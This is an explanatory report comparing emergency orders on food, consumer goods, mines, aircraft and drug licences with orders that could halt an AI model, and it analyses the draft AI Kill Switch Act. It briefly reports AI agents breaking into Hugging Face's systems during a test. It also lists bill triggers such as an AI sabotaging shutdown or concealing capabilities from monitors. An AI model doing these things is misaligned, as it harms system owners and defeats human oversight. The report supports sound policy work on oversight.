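# What an AI emergency order would act on, compared with orders on products, facilities and licences

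## What an emergency order names and what an AI system is made of

An emergency order is a binding government command to stop or restrict something at once, before any full hearing. Officials in many fields can issue one. A food regulator can stop sales of a contaminated batch, a mine inspector can close part of a mine, and an aviation authority can ground an aircraft type, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did with the Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 in March 2019. Orders of this kind name something clearly identifiable, such as a batch with a lot number or an aircraft with a type and a registration.

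An AI system is harder to name because it exists in several forms at once. It is a computation while a developer trains it and a file afterwards. It is also a service when customers use it over a network, and a component when other firms build it into their products. An order could name any of these, and the choice determines who must obey and how much danger the order removes.

Perez (2026) found in *The Law of Stop* that, as of October, the United States had no statute designed for emergency orders on AI models. The SAFE AI Act would create such a power, but it was still an outline on 19 November, when the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs published *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The evidence from 2026 therefore comes from bills and one improvised order, a June directive in which the Commerce Department applied export-control law to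 two models built by Anthropic.

### The four parts of an order

Any order of this kind has an addressee, the person or firm that must obey it, and a target, the thing, place, activity or permission that it stops or restricts. It also demands an act, and it should call for some proof that the addressee has carried the act out. Suppose that tests find salmonella in peanut butter from an invented company, Millbrook Foods. An order might read:

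> Millbrook Foods must immediately stop distributing peanut butter from lot 4417. It must tell every warehouse and shop that received the lot to stop selling it. It must report each day at noon how many of the lot's 12,000 jars it has found and set aside.

The order names an addressee (Millbrook), a target (lot 4417), an act (stopping distribution and passing the notice on) and a form of proof (the daily count). Its wording loosely follows the food recall law in section 350l of title 21 of the U.S. Code, which lets an official order the responsible company to stop distribution at once and alert everyone in the supply chain. The company can have an informal hearing within two days. Under the real law, progress reports come with the recall order that may follow that hearing, but the invented order requires them earlier.

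Each part can change while the others stay the same. The official could address the same order to a wholesaler, or could ask Millbrook to destroy the jars instead of setting them aside. AI orders offer a similar range of acts. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill described in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. Perez objects to the phrase "kill switch" because it makes stopping sound like a device that engineers install, when most of the difficulty lies in deciding who may stop what, and on what evidence.

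### From training run to user

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model called Heron on rented computers and sells access to it over the internet.

Heron starts as a very large set of random numbers and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. During the training run, the program works through text, code and other data. It predicts what comes next, measures its error, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce that error. Repeating this takes weeks or months on a compute cluster, a large set of linked AI chips that usually sits in one data centre. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most powerful models, covers those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting the developer's later modifications as well as the original run. If one chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs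 10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10¹¹ seconds of chip time, or roughly 3,200 years. Ten thousand such chips would finish it in about 116 days.

The developer controls the program and the data. In Heron's case, the chips belong to a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing. Either can stop the run, the developer by ending the job or the provider by cutting off the machines. The calculation then stops almost immediately, and the chips are free for other work.

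Very little of Heron disappears when that happens, because the developer has been saving checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of the numbers from part-way through the run. Developers save them at intervals so that they lose only hours of work, rather than months, if hardware fails. The files are stored on drives near the cluster, perhaps with backups elsewhere, and the developer decides who can open them. A stored checkpoint isn't running, so an order that only halts activity wouldn't affect it. The order would have to require the developer to delete the file, restrict access to it, or not resume training from it. A late checkpoint can also be run as a model, and may be nearly as capable as the finished one.

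After the main run, developers put a model through post-training, which is further training that teaches it to follow instructions, use software tools or refuse certain requests. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats training, post-training and inference (running a trained model to produce answers or actions) as separate things that a government may need to restrict. It separates them because controls on training matter less, and controls on inference more, once a dangerous model exists.

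All this computation produces a file of model weights, the final values of the numbers the model learned. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy of the model. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. To stop the weights from being used, someone has to delete them, encrypt them and withhold the key, or disconnect the drive, and has to do so separately for every copy.

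Legislators have not settled whether "the model" means the file of weights or something wider. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a June discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, defines an AI model as the set of parameter values or weights. The FRONTIER Act, a July bill, defines a weight as one number inside a frontier model, and identifies the model by its broad training data, its general purpose and the computing power that went into it. An order against "the model" would fairly clearly cover the weights under the June draft, but under the FRONTIER Act an official would do better to specify what the order covers.

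To run Heron, the developer loads the weights into the memory of many groups of chips, so that many copies can answer requests at the same time. The copies may be in several data centres. The developer holds the passwords and decides what runs, while the cloud provider controls the buildings, machines and power supply. Shutting down a copy clears it from the chips' memory but leaves the stored file intact, so the developer can load it again at any time.

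Some of the running copies serve the developer's own staff, who use Heron to write code, run experiments and test Heron itself. This internal use can begin before any customer has access to the model, and the term "deployment" does not always cover it. The FRONTIER Act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, and excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. The bill's emergency power therefore names internal use separately, alongside development and deployment, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

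Customers use Heron through an API endpoint, a network address where their software sends requests and receives answers. The weights stay on the developer's side. The developer can close the endpoint by configuring the servers to refuse requests or by cancelling the digital keys that identify each customer. This can happen quickly. Rozenshtein reports that Anthropic withdrew its two models within hours of the June letter. The running copies then receive no outside requests, though staff can still use them.

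Many of the customers are deployers, meaning firms or public bodies that build someone else's model into their own product or work. A pharmacy chain, for example, might use Heron to answer questions about prescriptions and to reorder stock. The chain holds an access key, its own software and its customers' records, but no copy of the weights. It can stop using Heron by switching the feature off. It can also remove Heron's permission to use the ordering system and leave the question service running.

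An abrupt stop upstream would come without warning, and any product that depends on the model would fail immediately. Perez compares this to process plants, where a sudden shutdown can cause the hazardous release it is meant to prevent, so the law requires trained operators to shut down in sequence.

The user is at the far end, with an account and whatever Heron has already produced. The developer or the pharmacy can close the account, but neither can take back an answer the user has read, and a program Heron wrote last week will run on the user's computer with no connection to Heron.

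If the developer publishes the weights, Heron becomes an open-weight model. Anyone may then download and run it, or make a derivative, which is a new model produced by further training, compression or merging with another model. Users no longer need the endpoint, so it is no longer an important place to intervene. Chips keep some of their importance. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that running open-weight models at scale still takes specialised computing that most people cannot afford, typically in centralised clusters.

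### Why an order on a thing binds a person

An order about files or chips has to bind the people who hold them, because only those people can comply or be penalized for refusing. The food order above targets lot 4417 but binds only Millbrook. Similarly, under the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, a court injunction binds the parties, their officers, agents, employees and attorneys, and anyone acting in concert with them. The reach of an agency's emergency order depends on its own statute, not on these rules.

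Section 334 of title 21 of the U.S. Code allows the American government to bring a court case against adulterated food itself, as in *United States v. 449 Cases, Containing Tomato Paste*, with an opinion by Judge Clark (1954). Seizure works for tomato paste because taking the cases removes the paste from its holder. If marshals seized a drive holding Heron's weights, they would have only one copy, and the developer could keep running the others. "Acting on weights" therefore nearly always means ordering whoever holds them to delete them, secure them or refrain from running them.

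This makes it essential to know who the holder is, and sometimes nobody does. In July 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that the company's defences stopped the intrusion but did not reveal its source, and that the developer OpenAI traced it to its own test four days later. Until then, an official could have seen the harm but would not have known whom to name in an order.

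### Four questions for any target

Four questions distinguish the targets an order can stop from those it can only name. They concern what Perez calls technical affordances, meaning what can be interrupted, where, and with what side effects.

1. Can the order identify the target exactly? In the Fifth Circuit's *Myers v. Stephen F. Austin State University* (2025), a federal appeals court threw out an injunction telling a university to "preserve" its women's sports teams. The university had already discontinued the bowling team, and the judges could not tell from the order whether it had to hire a coach, by what date, or how many competitions to enter. "Suspend Heron" has similar gaps, since a reader cannot tell whether it covers last month's checkpoint or the developer's own tests. Brand names are a poor guide. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same model with different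 safeguards, according to Perez, so an order naming only one product could have left the same weights in service under the other name.

2. Does the addressee control it? Heron's developer can close the endpoint and end a training run on its own. The cloud provider can cut the power to a rack of machines but may not know which customer's job is Heron. Food law has met this problem in warehouses that store goods for other companies: under the U.S. Code, the recall notice must give such a warehouse enough information to pick out the food in question. A deployer controls its own product and nothing further up the path.

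3. Can an outsider see that it has stopped? Anyone can send a request to a closed endpoint and watch it fail. Activity inside a data centre is harder to judge from outside. Barnett and colleagues rate periodic inspections of data centres, and controls applied at the data centre itself, as technologically ready. They give their lowest rating to monitoring by software and to controls built into the chips. An inspector can confirm that a hall of machines is switched off much more easily than that a busy hall has stopped running one particular model. Deletion is harder still to confirm, because an empty drive is no evidence about other drives.

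4. Does stopping it stop the other copies? Millbrook packed 12,000 jars, and its daily count can approach that total because jars do not multiply. Weights have no such total. A holder can copy the file without altering the original, and closing one endpoint has no effect on a copy that runs elsewhere. The answer depends heavily on how far the weights have travelled by the date of the order. While every copy is still with the developer, one addressee can stop them all, and after a public release nobody has a complete list of the people an order would need to reach.

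## How orders on products, sites, aircraft and licences work

### Food and consumer products

The FDA, the US food and drug regulator, has ordered a food recall only once. The Congressional Research Service's *Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Response* (2026) dates that order to 2018. The food was powdered kratom, a plant product taken as a supplement. Six samples linked to a Las Vegas company, Triangle Pharmanaturals, had tested positive for salmonella. On 30 March the FDA formally asked the company to recall the powder voluntarily. The company did nothing, and on 31 March the FDA ordered it to stop distribution. Triangle never asked for a hearing, so the FDA ordered the recall.

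This order covered every food containing powdered kratom that Triangle had made, packed or held, whereas the invented order to Millbrook Foods named specific lots. To list the contaminated lots, the FDA would have needed company records that Triangle had refused to show investigators. The FDA could name three of the products but suspected that there were other brands. Because the order was defined by company and ingredient, it covered any other brands too, along with any uncontaminated powder.

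A lot number lets an official act against one batch without affecting the rest of a company's goods. The U.S. Code also lets the FDA limit a stop on distribution to certain regions or markets if that would not endanger the public, and requires its public notice, where practicable, to tell consumers about similar foods that are safe to keep. Recall orders are rare, partly because only the head of the agency can issue them and partly because companies tend to recall products voluntarily first. Raw Farm, a Californian dairy, at first refused to recall raw cheddar that officials had linked to an *E. coli* outbreak, then did so voluntarily on 2 April 2026, 18 days after the government announced its investigation. Some members of Congress had urged the company and the FDA to get the cheese off the market, so it is hard to tell how much the FDA's unused power to order a recall influenced the company's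 decision.

After an order or a voluntary recall, the goods are still wherever they were distributed. In 2025 a manufacturer recalled infant formula linked to an outbreak of botulism, and federal and state officials made more than 4,000 checks in shops. The FDA (2025) said in an open letter to the food industry that over 175 shops in 36 states still had the formula on sale. One was selling it more than three weeks after the recall began, and another had put it on special offer. Several had put tins returned by customers back on the shelf. Some retailers had not heard about the recall, and others were unsure which lot numbers it covered.

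Household goods are harder still, because many have no lot number an owner could find. In February 2026 a company recalled three models of Vevor baby gate because a child could get trapped in them. According to the notice reproduced in Justia's *Recalls*, the brand name is on a label on the gate's corner post, but the model number is only on the packaging and in the manual. A parent who has thrown those away has to identify the model by measuring how far the screen extends.

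Most recalls of this sort are agreements between a company and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US regulator for household products. The company signs a plan to repair, replace or refund the product and reports its progress each month. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, counted 259 voluntary recalls in the 2019 fiscal year, covering about 20 million units. The CPSC judges them by one measure:

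> correction rate = units refunded, replaced or repaired ÷ units recalled

Across 865 recall cases that closed in fiscal years 2014 to 2016, the correction rate was 65 percent, according to Williams (2018), in *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report*. That figure includes stock still with manufacturers, distributors and shops. The rate seems to be much lower for children's products. WHIO-TV reported that the non-profit Kids In Danger examined recalls from 2022 and found that owners or sellers had returned, repaired or destroyed only 22 percent of the items. The sample was incomplete, because only 34 of the 96 files that the group requested came back with enough data, according to its *Recall Reality Report* (2024). Results also varied widely, and one brand of baby bottle reached 100 percent.

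The two percentages come from different years and products, so they are not evidence of a decline. Both could even describe the same recall. Suppose a company recalls 10,000 heaters, of which 5,500 are still in warehouses and shops and 4,500 are in people's homes. The company retrieves all of the unsold heaters, and 1,000 owners send theirs back. The overall rate is 6,500 ÷ 10,000, or 65 percent. Among the heaters in homes, where they could start a fire, it is 1,000 ÷ 4,500, or about 22 percent.

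The measure can also understate success. In GAO's example, a parent who hears that a toy from a fast-food meal has been recalled will probably throw it away. That removes the hazard, but the toy still counts as uncorrected. The CPSC can't easily fill this gap with its own checks. For recalls that closed between January 2016 and May 2020, it made an average of 8.57 checks per recall, counting each shop visit, call or email to a consumer, or online search as one check. One recall of about 317,000 units with 27 reported injuries received no checks, while another of about 26,000 units with no injuries received 25. A quarter of companies sent in fewer than half of the monthly reports they owed.

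Recalled goods also return to the market. In 2025, the CPSC sent online marketplaces more than 88,250 notices asking them to take down recalled or otherwise unlawful products.

### Recall by software update

A recall is much easier for a car maker that can send software to its vehicles. In early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because a test version of its driver-assistance software let them roll slowly through stop signs. It removed that feature over the air, so owners could keep using their cars and did not have to visit a garage. Each car has a unique identification number and a data connection to the manufacturer, so Tesla could send the change to the right vehicles and see which ones had installed it.

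The company carried out this recall under pressure from the regulator, and no official issued an emergency order. The recall shows what an order could achieve where the recipient has a working connection to every unit. That connection matters more than the number of units. Retrieving 54,000 baby gates would take months of letters and advertisements, and most might never come back.

Even when a recall reaches every unit, the danger may remain. In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars in the United States to add warnings and controls to Autopilot, its system for assisted steering and speed. The following April the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, because cars that had received it were still crashing. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could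 easily reverse that part. Regulators can easily count installations, but they also have to find out whether the new software reduces crashes.

### Mines

Under section 817(a) of title 30 of the U.S. Code, a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger in a mine must determine the area it affects and order the mine's operator to take people out of that area and keep them out. The written order must describe the danger and the area. It lasts until an inspector finds that the danger and its cause no longer exist. People the operator needs to fix the problem may stay in or enter the area, as may certain officials and miners' representatives.

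The inspector on the spot makes the decision, whereas a food recall needs the head of the FDA. The inspector can also match the area the order covers to the hazard. It may be the whole mine if methane has built up throughout, or a few metres of tunnel if one stretch of roof is loose, in which case work can continue elsewhere. Nobody has to trace anything, because a tunnel cannot be sold or shipped. The operator controls the entrances, and an inspector can walk to the boundary and see whether anyone is inside the area.

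The order works by separating people from a danger that can hurt them only if they are nearby. A data centre is also a known place with a known operator, but an order on it would have to stop the machines, because removing the staff would do little about a model that people elsewhere were using.

Site orders are temporary, and an operator can correct one hazard after another without making the mine safe overall. Upper Big Branch, a coal mine in West Virginia, received 48 withdrawal orders in 2009. These came under a related part of mining law that deals with repeated serious violations, and they too end when the operator corrects the violation. Work resumed each time. In April 2010 an explosion at the mine killed 29 people. Federal investigators later found that the company had routinely warned workers underground when inspectors arrived, which gave them time to tidy up before the inspection.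 When inspectors have to enter through the operator's gate, the operator knows they are coming before they see the site.

### Aircraft

Aviation regulators can specify which aircraft an order covers by their design. Aircraft of one type share an approved design, so a flaw in one is a reason to suspect the others. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed soon after take-off, killing 346 people. On 13 March 2019 the FAA issued an emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), which barred airlines with a US operating certificate from flying either model and barred everyone from flying them in US territory.

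The order therefore covered a flight because of who operated it or where it took place. An American airline flying a MAX between two Caribbean islands would have broken the first prohibition, and a Canadian airline landing one in Chicago would have broken the second. An Ethiopian airline flying one from Addis Ababa to Nairobi would have broken neither.

A third hook is registration. Each civil aircraft is on one country's register and carries a mark that identifies it. The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019) counted 387 MAX aircraft worldwide as of 11 March, of which 74 were on the US register. The other 313 were mostly a matter for other governments. The European Union's aviation agency (EASA) acted a day before the FAA. Its *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX* (2019) suspended flights into, within or out of EU territory by foreign airlines that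 held EASA's authorisation. The worldwide grounding consisted of many national orders on the same target.

The small number of operators helped. The FAA's notice to other governments names all 59 in a single paragraph. The penalties were also suited to companies that wanted to keep flying. A small business or an individual other than a crew member faced up to $13,333 per flight, and a pilot faced up to $1,466 or the loss of their certificate. An airline could lose its certificate, which would have ended its flights in every type of aircraft.

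To let flights stop safely, the FAA's 737 MAX grounding order allowed aircraft already in the air to continue to their next planned landing, but they could not take off again. The FAA could issue special permits for flights without passengers to move aircraft to storage or for repair. The agency lifted the order in parts in 2020. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) immediately released newly certificated aircraft and foreign-registered ones, because other rules now covered them. For the existing American fleet, a directive replaced the order and required specific corrections before further flight.

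The FAA was able to choose a narrower target in January 2024, after a door plug, the panel that fills an unused door opening, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 in flight. Its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2024-02-51* (2024) applied to 737-9 aircraft "with a mid cabin door plug installed". FlightGlobal put the world fleet of 737-9s at 215 and the number covered at 171, so the directive did not cover about 44 aircraft. Airlines could tell at once which of their aircraft had the plug. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024) lists 144 of the covered aircraft as being on the US register.

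The FAA sent that directive to every American owner and operator it knew of, and the directive bound each of them on receipt. Publication in the government's official journal later that month extended it to anyone the agency had missed. Each aircraft could fly again once the operator had inspected it by an approved method and fixed any faults. Airlines could identify the affected aircraft in minutes, and the agency expected each inspection to take four to eight hours. But the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) shows that settling on the method took much longer, which kept the aircraft out of use. The agency approved a method on 8 January, and by the next day Boeing was revising its instructions. By 17 January airlines had inspected a first group of 40, but the aircraft remained grounded while officials studied the results.

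An order can also start too narrow. In November 2025 an engine and the pylon holding it to the wing came off a UPS cargo plane during take-off. The FAA grounded the MD-11, the model involved, on 8 November. Six days later it added the MD-10 and the DC-10, which have similar pylons. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) put the total at 167 US-registered aircraft. Investigators had not established why the engine came off, so the agency relied on the shared design. It could do this quickly because it holds records of how the models are related. Any regulator that wants to stop a product and others closely related to it will need similar records.

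The flights the FAA still allowed depended on the danger. In 2019 it could permit non-passenger flights for repair or storage. In 2024 it would permit only unpressurised flights, because cabin pressure can push a door plug out. In 2025 it allowed special flights only if an official approved each one, because an engine can fall off even when the aircraft is empty. *MD-11 Cargo Planes Return to Air After Deadly UPS Crash in Louisville* reports that FedEx eventually began flying its MD-11s again after the FAA approved a repair by Boeing, while UPS retired its fleet.

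### Licences

A licensing authority can stop a business without acting on anything it owns. In the United States, anyone who distributes or dispenses controlled drugs such as oxycodone needs a registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), generally a separate one for each main place of business. Section 824(d) of title 21 of the U.S. Code lets the government suspend a registration immediately, before the hearing on whether the holder keeps it.

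In February 2012 the DEA suspended the registration of a warehouse in Lakeland, Florida, that belonged to Cardinal Health, one of the country's largest drug wholesalers. The drugs stayed on their shelves, but Cardinal could no longer lawfully ship controlled drugs from the building. It could still ship other medicines. The DEA was concerned about where the drugs were going, which the suspension addressed directly, so the agency did not have to find a particular batch of tablets or show that any tablet was defective.

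Other businesses do much of the enforcement. A supplier must check that a customer is registered before shipping it controlled drugs, unless it already knows that the customer is. A supplier that ignores a suspension risks its own registration. A suspended pharmacy may therefore be unable to restock, even if no inspector visits. The law also allows the authorities to seal the remaining stock if they do not trust the registration holder with it, which adds an order on the goods to the order on the registration.

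The order acts on a permission, so it affects only those who have one and want to keep it. Someone who sells pills from a car has no registration to lose. The order's reach also depends on what the licence covers. Cardinal's other warehouses had their own registrations, which stayed in force when the Lakeland one was suspended. If the DEA had issued one registration for the whole company, suspending it would have had a much larger effect, but would also have cut off hospitals and pharmacies that had nothing to do with the problem. The legislature decides what a licence covers when it designs the licence, before any emergency, and an official can't suspend a permission that the law never required.

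### What makes these targets enforceable

All these orders depend on features that existed before the emergency. One is a mark that stays with the object, such as an aircraft's registration. Kratom powder has no such mark once someone tips it into a jar, so the FDA advised people to throw away any kratom that was no longer in its original packaging. The baby gate is an intermediate case because the brand is on the gate but the model number is on the box, which the owner has probably thrown away.

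An order also works better when the regulator knows where its target is. A mine stays where it is, and an aircraft needs an airport. A product is in a known place only until a customer takes it home, which is consistent with the low completion rates for recalls of children's goods. Regulators can make up for not knowing where a product is if they know who has it. Williams reports that recalls work best when the company can contact buyers directly, and the CPSC has looked for ways to get more people to register what they buy. The FAA starts with this advantage because aircraft owners have to register.

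The regulator also has to be able to afford to check that the activity has stopped. Anyone at an airport can see whether a grounded aircraft has moved, and each unlawful flight leaves records with people outside the airline. An inspector has to visit a shop to check that a product missing from the shelves isn't still in the storeroom. The CPSC can't check a million homes, so it relies on companies to report and then checks a small sample of addresses.

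The last feature is that a physical object can be in only one place, so a partly successful order is still useful. If a company retrieves 65 percent of its faulty heaters, 65 percent fewer can catch fire. Retrieving 65 percent of the copies of Heron's weights would not guarantee a similar reduction in risk.

The table applies the four questions for any target to each kind of order. In the last column, "copies" means other units of the same product, other dangerous areas, or other businesses doing the same thing.

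| Kind of order | Can the order identify the target exactly? | Does the addressee control it? | Can an outsider see that it has stopped? | Does stopping it stop the other copies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product recall | Usually, if the lot or model number is on the object and the company shares its records | Yes for stock the company still holds; no for goods in shops and homes | In shops, by visiting; in homes, hardly at all | No. Someone has to reach each unit, but missed units do not multiply |
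| Recall by software update | Yes, by vehicle number and software version | Largely, while the car is connected and the owner cannot undo the change | The maker can see installation; whether the danger has gone takes longer to establish | Yes for every connected vehicle that installs the update |
| Mine withdrawal | Yes. The inspector marks out the area | Yes. The operator controls the entrances | Yes during a visit, though the operator may have warning | No. Other areas and other mines carry on, and the same hazard can return |
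| Aircraft grounding | Yes, by model, installed part and registration | Yes. The airline decides what flies | Yes. Flights are easy to observe and leave records | Yes within the regulator's reach; aircraft elsewhere need orders from other governments |
| Licence suspension | Yes, by registration number and address | Yes for the holder's own dealings | Partly. Trading partners can check the registration, but secret sales are hard to see | No. Other licensed sites continue, and unlicensed dealers have nothing to suspend |

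## The case for stopping access to a deployed model

Most people who use Heron, including anyone who wants to misuse it, reach it through its developer's servers. The developer can therefore remove most of the danger to the public at once by closing the endpoint, without having to find or recover anything first. An order on access would work much like Tesla's recall by software update, but more completely, because Heron's customers never had a copy of the model.

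An order on access is also easy to reverse. The weights stay on the developer's drives, so service can resume as soon as the official lifts the order. The Commerce Department lifted its June controls on two Anthropic models later the same month, and the company redeployed both, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. If an official closes an endpoint by mistake, the developer and its customers lose some days of service, whereas a mistaken order to delete weights could do permanent damage. Officials in an emergency usually have incomplete evidence, so reversibility is probably the best reason to try stopping access first.

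The burden of stopping access falls largely on customers who have done nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised the problem of how businesses would keep operating if the government ordered a model offline. Some companies already want their own kill switch, and TechTarget reports that they are adding similar provisions to their contracts with AI vendors.

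### How a developer closes an endpoint

Each request to Heron first reaches a gateway, a server that checks that the customer's key is valid and the account is within its limits. The gateway then passes the request to one of the running copies. If Heron is working as an agent, taking actions through software tools, a single job may involve hundreds of requests. The developer can intervene at any stage.

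| Measure | What the developer does | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking accounts | Cancels the keys of particular customers | Everyone else's use, and a blocked user's use under a new name |
| Throttling | Caps how many requests an account can make in a given time | Slow use, including a single dangerous request |
| Disabling a capability | Switches off a tool such as web browsing, or filters out requests on one subject | Other uses, and requests that get past the filter |
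| Falling back | Sends requests to an older model | Customers' products, perhaps with worse results |
| Revoking all keys | Sets the gateway to refuse every outside request | Use by the developer's own staff |
| Stopping inference | Ends the program on every server running Heron | Nothing, until someone loads the weights again |

The right measure depends on the danger. Suppose criminals are using Heron to search company networks for weaknesses, and their campaign needs 100,000 requests a day. If the developer caps each account at 500 requests a day, they will need 200 accounts, which are expensive to run and easier to notice. The cap would not stop someone who needs only one answer about how to grow a pathogen. To prevent that, the developer would have to block the subject or close the service. Falling back to an older model keeps customers' products working, but only helps if the older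 model does not have the same fault.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out this graduated approach for AI developers. Because some catastrophic risks may appear only after a model is in use, they proposed a cycle of preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) summarises their options as limits on users, frequency of access, capabilities and types of use, and finally shutdown. Developers can combine these options, but need to set thresholds for action and keep continuous logs. O'Brien and colleagues list harm to the company and coordination problems among the disincentives to acting. A developer that takes its best model offline may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, which is one reason to give a government the power to order a shutdown.

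### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US bill closest to this approach is H.R. 9917, whose main heading uses the paper's term in the phrase "graduated deployment-corrections framework". Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Lieu's office also published a draft dated 13 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The draft's main thresholds, deadlines and penalties match those in two summaries of the introduced bill, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) and PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*, though some wording may have changed in those ten days. By late October the bill had 12 cosponsors, two of them Republicans. In late November it was still in committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the Congress ended.

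**The four capabilities.** Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue a rule through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal cybersecurity agency. The rule would require each covered company to be able to do four things:

1. stop inference
2. end users' access
3. suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as risky
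4. shut the system down

Ending users' access to Heron is different from stopping inference, because the developer's staff could still use the model. The draft does not define "shut down", so it is unclear what shutting Heron down would involve beyond stopping inference. It could mean taking the supporting software offline as well. An official would do better to order the company to stop inference on every copy than to "shut down Heron".

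The list does not include throttling, disabling a capability or falling back to an earlier version. The Secretary only has to consider requiring companies to have these milder tools, along with the risk that using them could disrupt critical infrastructure. The press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu goes further than the draft and describes throttling as an ability that developers must maintain.

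If the Secretary determines, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred, the Secretary may order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The action "may" include any of the four capabilities, so the Secretary could probably order something milder, such as a cap on requests, but a company that had never built the tool for that might be unable to comply quickly.

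The company must preserve the model weights and telemetry (automatic records of how the system has been running), notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. It must do all this "as soon as practicable", with no fixed deadline. Preserving the weights lets investigators study what happened and lets service resume, but it also leaves a dangerous file that someone could steal.

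When the company confirms compliance, the Secretary must audit that claim using telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. This goes well beyond the monthly reports the CPSC relies on. The audit is needed because a failed request does not show whether staff are still running the model. If the company never confirms compliance, the duty to audit does not begin, and the Secretary would have to use the bill's general powers to investigate and issue subpoenas.

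A company under an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and if the Secretary does not respond in that time, the request is denied. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order, if it files within 60 days. The draft gives these rights only to the company, so a hospital that lost an important service could not use either route. The draft also sets no expiry date for an order and, unlike the mining law, no test for lifting it.

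A company that defies an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, and other violations could bring up to $2 million a day. The Secretary can impose these penalties only after notice and the chance of a hearing, although the order itself requires neither. A model that earns $500 million a year, the minimum for coverage, brings in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty is more than 14 times its daily revenue. A model that earns $10 billion a year brings in about $27 million a day, so its developer could pay the maximum and still have revenue left over. For a developer of that size, the Attorney General's power to ask a court to enforce the law may be a more serious threat.

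An exception for technical defects could weaken all of this. A violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count as a violation if the developer corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. The exception applies to the whole section, including emergency orders, although it seems sensible for paperwork or a faulty log. If the shutdown mechanism failed on the day of an order, the developer could argue that it had a month to repair it.

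### Which developers the Act would cover

The draft defines "covered technology" as an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at the market price for cloud computing. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours. With chips that perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, as in the earlier example, that is 50 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵, or 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. If the rental price halves, the threshold doubles to 3.6 × 10²⁶. A fall in prices would therefore take some models out of coverage without making them any less dangerous.

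To be a "covered entity", a company must operate such a system, or one that incorporates it. It must also offer the technology to third parties through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A lawyer interviewed by TechTarget thought few companies would reach that figure, which should reassure ordinary deployers. A cloud provider that resold access to Heron could be covered if it earned enough from doing so.

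Read strictly, the revenue test does not cover a model in the calendar year it goes on sale. Suppose Heron goes on sale in March 2027 and earns $2 billion by December. Because it earned nothing in 2026, its developer would not be a covered entity for Heron until January 2028. By then the developer may have replaced Heron with a newer model that also has no revenue from the previous year. A court might avoid this result by treating a family of models as one technology, but the draft does not say that it should.

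An unreleased model fails at an earlier step because the developer does not offer it to anyone. However dangerous Heron is in the laboratory, its developer would not have to maintain a way to shut it down, and the Secretary could not order a shutdown.

The Act would probably not cover developers who only publish weights either. Posting a file for download is not obviously a hosted service, although a lawyer could argue that it is a "similar mechanism". Even if that argument succeeded, a free download brings in no direct revenue. The Act is more likely to cover a large company that runs the published model for paying customers.

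The Secretary could close some of these gaps. The draft requires the Secretary to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" every year, and to consider how developers make model weights available. A new definition could cover developers who publish weights, but it could not give them control over copies on other people's machines.

### What would have to happen first

The government could not use its power over access until a covered incident had occurred. The list has four kinds:

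- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

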